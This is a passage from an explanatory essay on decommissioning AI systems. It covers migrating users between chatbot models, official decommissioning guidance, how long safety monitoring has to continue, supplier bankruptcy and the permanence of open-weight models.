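| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the differences in recognising a crisis and avoiding harmful advice were statistically significant. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But on panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored about two points lower than GPT-4o for avoiding harmful advice. Moving users to GPT-5-mini therefore reduced the risk of missing a crisis but increased the risk of giving harmful advice.

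The result on empathy is less convincing than the paper's title suggests. Scores were so close to the maximum that the test had little room to detect a difference, and a grader may not notice whatever made the newer models feel cold to their users. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, whereas the paying users who lost GPT-4o in 2026 mostly moved to larger ones. The evidence on risk is more useful because it shows that an average over several kinds of safety can hide opposite changes. Keeman and Keeman's combined safety score barely differed between the models.

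A company that moves users to a successor should therefore treat the move like any other release. It should test the successor on those users' tasks, switch them over gradually and monitor the system afterwards. This takes time. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period for organisations to adapt, and Anthropic advises developers to test replacements well before the retirement date.

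The provider also chooses what happens to customers who haven't moved by then. Anthropic returns an error when a program calls a retired model, so the customer finds out at once but the program may stop working. Automatic replacement, as in ChatGPT, keeps the service running but can change its answers without anyone noticing. An error is usually better for a program that makes important decisions, if a person can take over. Most people would probably prefer automatic replacement for casual conversation.

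### What official guidance asks for

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) treats decommissioning as a separate stage, with seven requirements. Under the standard, agencies "must" meet these requirements, although the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) only "encouraged" agencies to begin applying it.

Suppose an agency wants to retire a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. It first lists which parts it will shut down and which it will reuse, then works out who and what depends on them. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on an EU website, recommends checking both upstream, for systems that feed data into the AI system, and downstream, for those that use its output. For example, a program may copy the latest benefit rates into the chatbot every night, and a call centre may display the chatbot's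 summaries to its staff. The text describes a retired fraud detector that keeps sending people false alarms about their credit cards because someone forgot to switch off a connection.

The agency then tells staff and users when the chatbot will close, why, and what will replace it. The announcement can reveal users the agency didn't know about. The training text suggests recording the system's final performance and, if the system is critical, briefly running the old and new systems in parallel. The agency can use the final record to compare the successor with the old system.

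At shutdown, the agency keeps the records it needs for audits, wipes or reuses the computers, closes any cloud services and writes a final report. If the chatbot is an agent, the agency should also end the chatbot's processes and deal with its memory, tools and logs, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*. Otherwise the agent's email account or access key might still work after the agent is gone.

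Some of these duties conflict. The agency has to delete personal data it no longer needs but keep evidence of how the system behaved, and in the EU a provider must keep certain documents for ten years. The agency therefore needs to sort the data before wiping anything. The weights are harder to deal with because a model can memorise personal information from its training data. The training text recommends protecting an archived model as carefully as the raw data unless the owner has checked that nobody can extract such information. Keeping weights indefinitely, as Anthropic has promised to do, may therefore also preserve personal data.

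Much less information is available on retiring military AI. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began a two-year project on it in March 2026, and UNIDIR's *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026) calls current practice opaque. The project aims to contribute to international technical standards, but it must first define "end of life" for software, which doesn't wear out as a vehicle does. It will also examine repurposing as a form of decommissioning. Repurposing calls for caution because a reused part can still be connected to its former job, as Knight's old flag was.

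### When monitoring can taper or stop

UNIDIR describes end of life as the point at which a system is no longer fit for purpose. By that definition, a system can keep running past its end of life, as Epic's first sepsis alarm arguably did in many hospitals. If monitoring stopped at that point, it would stop when patients needed it most. Monitoring until end of life therefore makes sense only if "end of life" means that no live copy of the system, and nothing that depends on one, is still running.

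A company doesn't have to keep up every kind of monitoring until a system is retired. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* lists many things to monitor, including accuracy, harmful outputs, security, costs and how well people work with the system. If a system will close in two months, there is little point in studying how staff could use it better. Checks for harmful outputs and attacks have to continue, because both can happen until the system is shut down.

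How much to check depends on the traffic. Suppose an old model handles 0.1% of a service's 10 million daily conversations, or 10,000 a day. To notice a doubling in dangerous answers from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the company still needs about 235,000 graded conversations, which the whole service supplies in 34 minutes and the old model in 23.5 days. The number of extra dangerous answers in that time is the same in both cases:

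235,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 24

This assumes that the company grades every conversation. If it grades only 1%, detection takes 100 times as long and about 2,350 extra dangerous answers reach users, again regardless of traffic. So a company can grade fewer conversations as users leave, but if it also grades a smaller share of them, more people will be harmed before it notices a fault.

There are two reasons to taper monitoring more cautiously than this suggests. First, the last users of a model may differ from those who left. Some people who stayed with GPT-4o for emotional support, for example, may have been at higher risk than the average user. Second, some systems keep learning while in use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate* warns that these systems can change without a formal update and need closer monitoring. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how they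 will behave in future.

Switching off the last server isn't quite the moment to stop either, because forgotten programs may still be sending requests. A company can look for them during the notice period, and Anthropic lets customers export a record of which access keys have used which models. But a program that runs once a year, on a date unrelated to the notice, has only a

60 / 365 ≈ 16%

chance of running in a 60-day period. It would be sensible to keep recording failed requests for at least a year after retirement, and to contact whoever is sending them. That costs very little compared with running the model. When a year has passed without requests, the access keys no longer work and someone has dealt with the data, the company can reasonably stop.

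### If the company fails first

A company that goes bankrupt can't keep monitoring its AI system. If the system runs on the company's servers, it will stop when nobody pays for them. Customers will then lose it without notice, and someone will still have to deal with the stored data. If customers run their own copies, the system may stay in use for years with nobody to investigate its faults. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights for at least as long as the company exists, but that promise doesn't bind anyone afterwards.

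A buyer may take on the duties along with the business. Knight's parent company merged with another firm in July 2013, and Knight was part of the merged group when the SEC settled its case that October. If there is no buyer, customers bear the cost of monitoring, because only they can still see what the system is doing, though this seems unfair.

Customers can use the contract to prepare for a supplier's failure. A hospital that buys an alarm could require the supplier to leave its documentation, test data and monitoring tools with a third party, which would release them if the supplier failed. The hospital would still need staff who could use them. Before a system is released, regulators could also make its supplier set aside money for monitoring it, but that would raise prices and might keep small firms out of the market. For most systems, it would be cheaper to agree beforehand that the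 customer will stop using the system within a few months if nobody is left to maintain it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

On 5 August 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI could take GPT-4o away from most users and return it within a week because the model ran on servers the company controlled. It can't withdraw downloaded copies of the other two models, which run without contacting OpenAI and would keep working even if it deleted the original files. It also can't know how many copies exist.

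A developer therefore can't stop all use of such a model, or even tell whether it has stopped. The last known copy might be shut down in 2030, and someone might load another from an old disk in 2035. A duty on the developer to monitor the model until all use stops would never end, and the developer couldn't fulfil it anyway because it doesn't see the conversations.

It makes more sense to give the duty to monitor to whoever runs each copy. A clinic that uses a downloaded model to answer patients' questions can keep logs, grade answers and decide when to switch it off. The developer can still publish faults it learns about and release corrected versions, although it can't make anyone install them. Some people won't monitor their copies. That matters little if someone is using one to write poems at home, but criminals who want a model without safeguards won't monitor theirs either.

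The permanence of downloadable models also has advantages. People who are fond of a model can keep it without petitioning a company, and a hospital can go on using the exact version it tested. But nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public, so the developer has to look for unacceptable risks before release.
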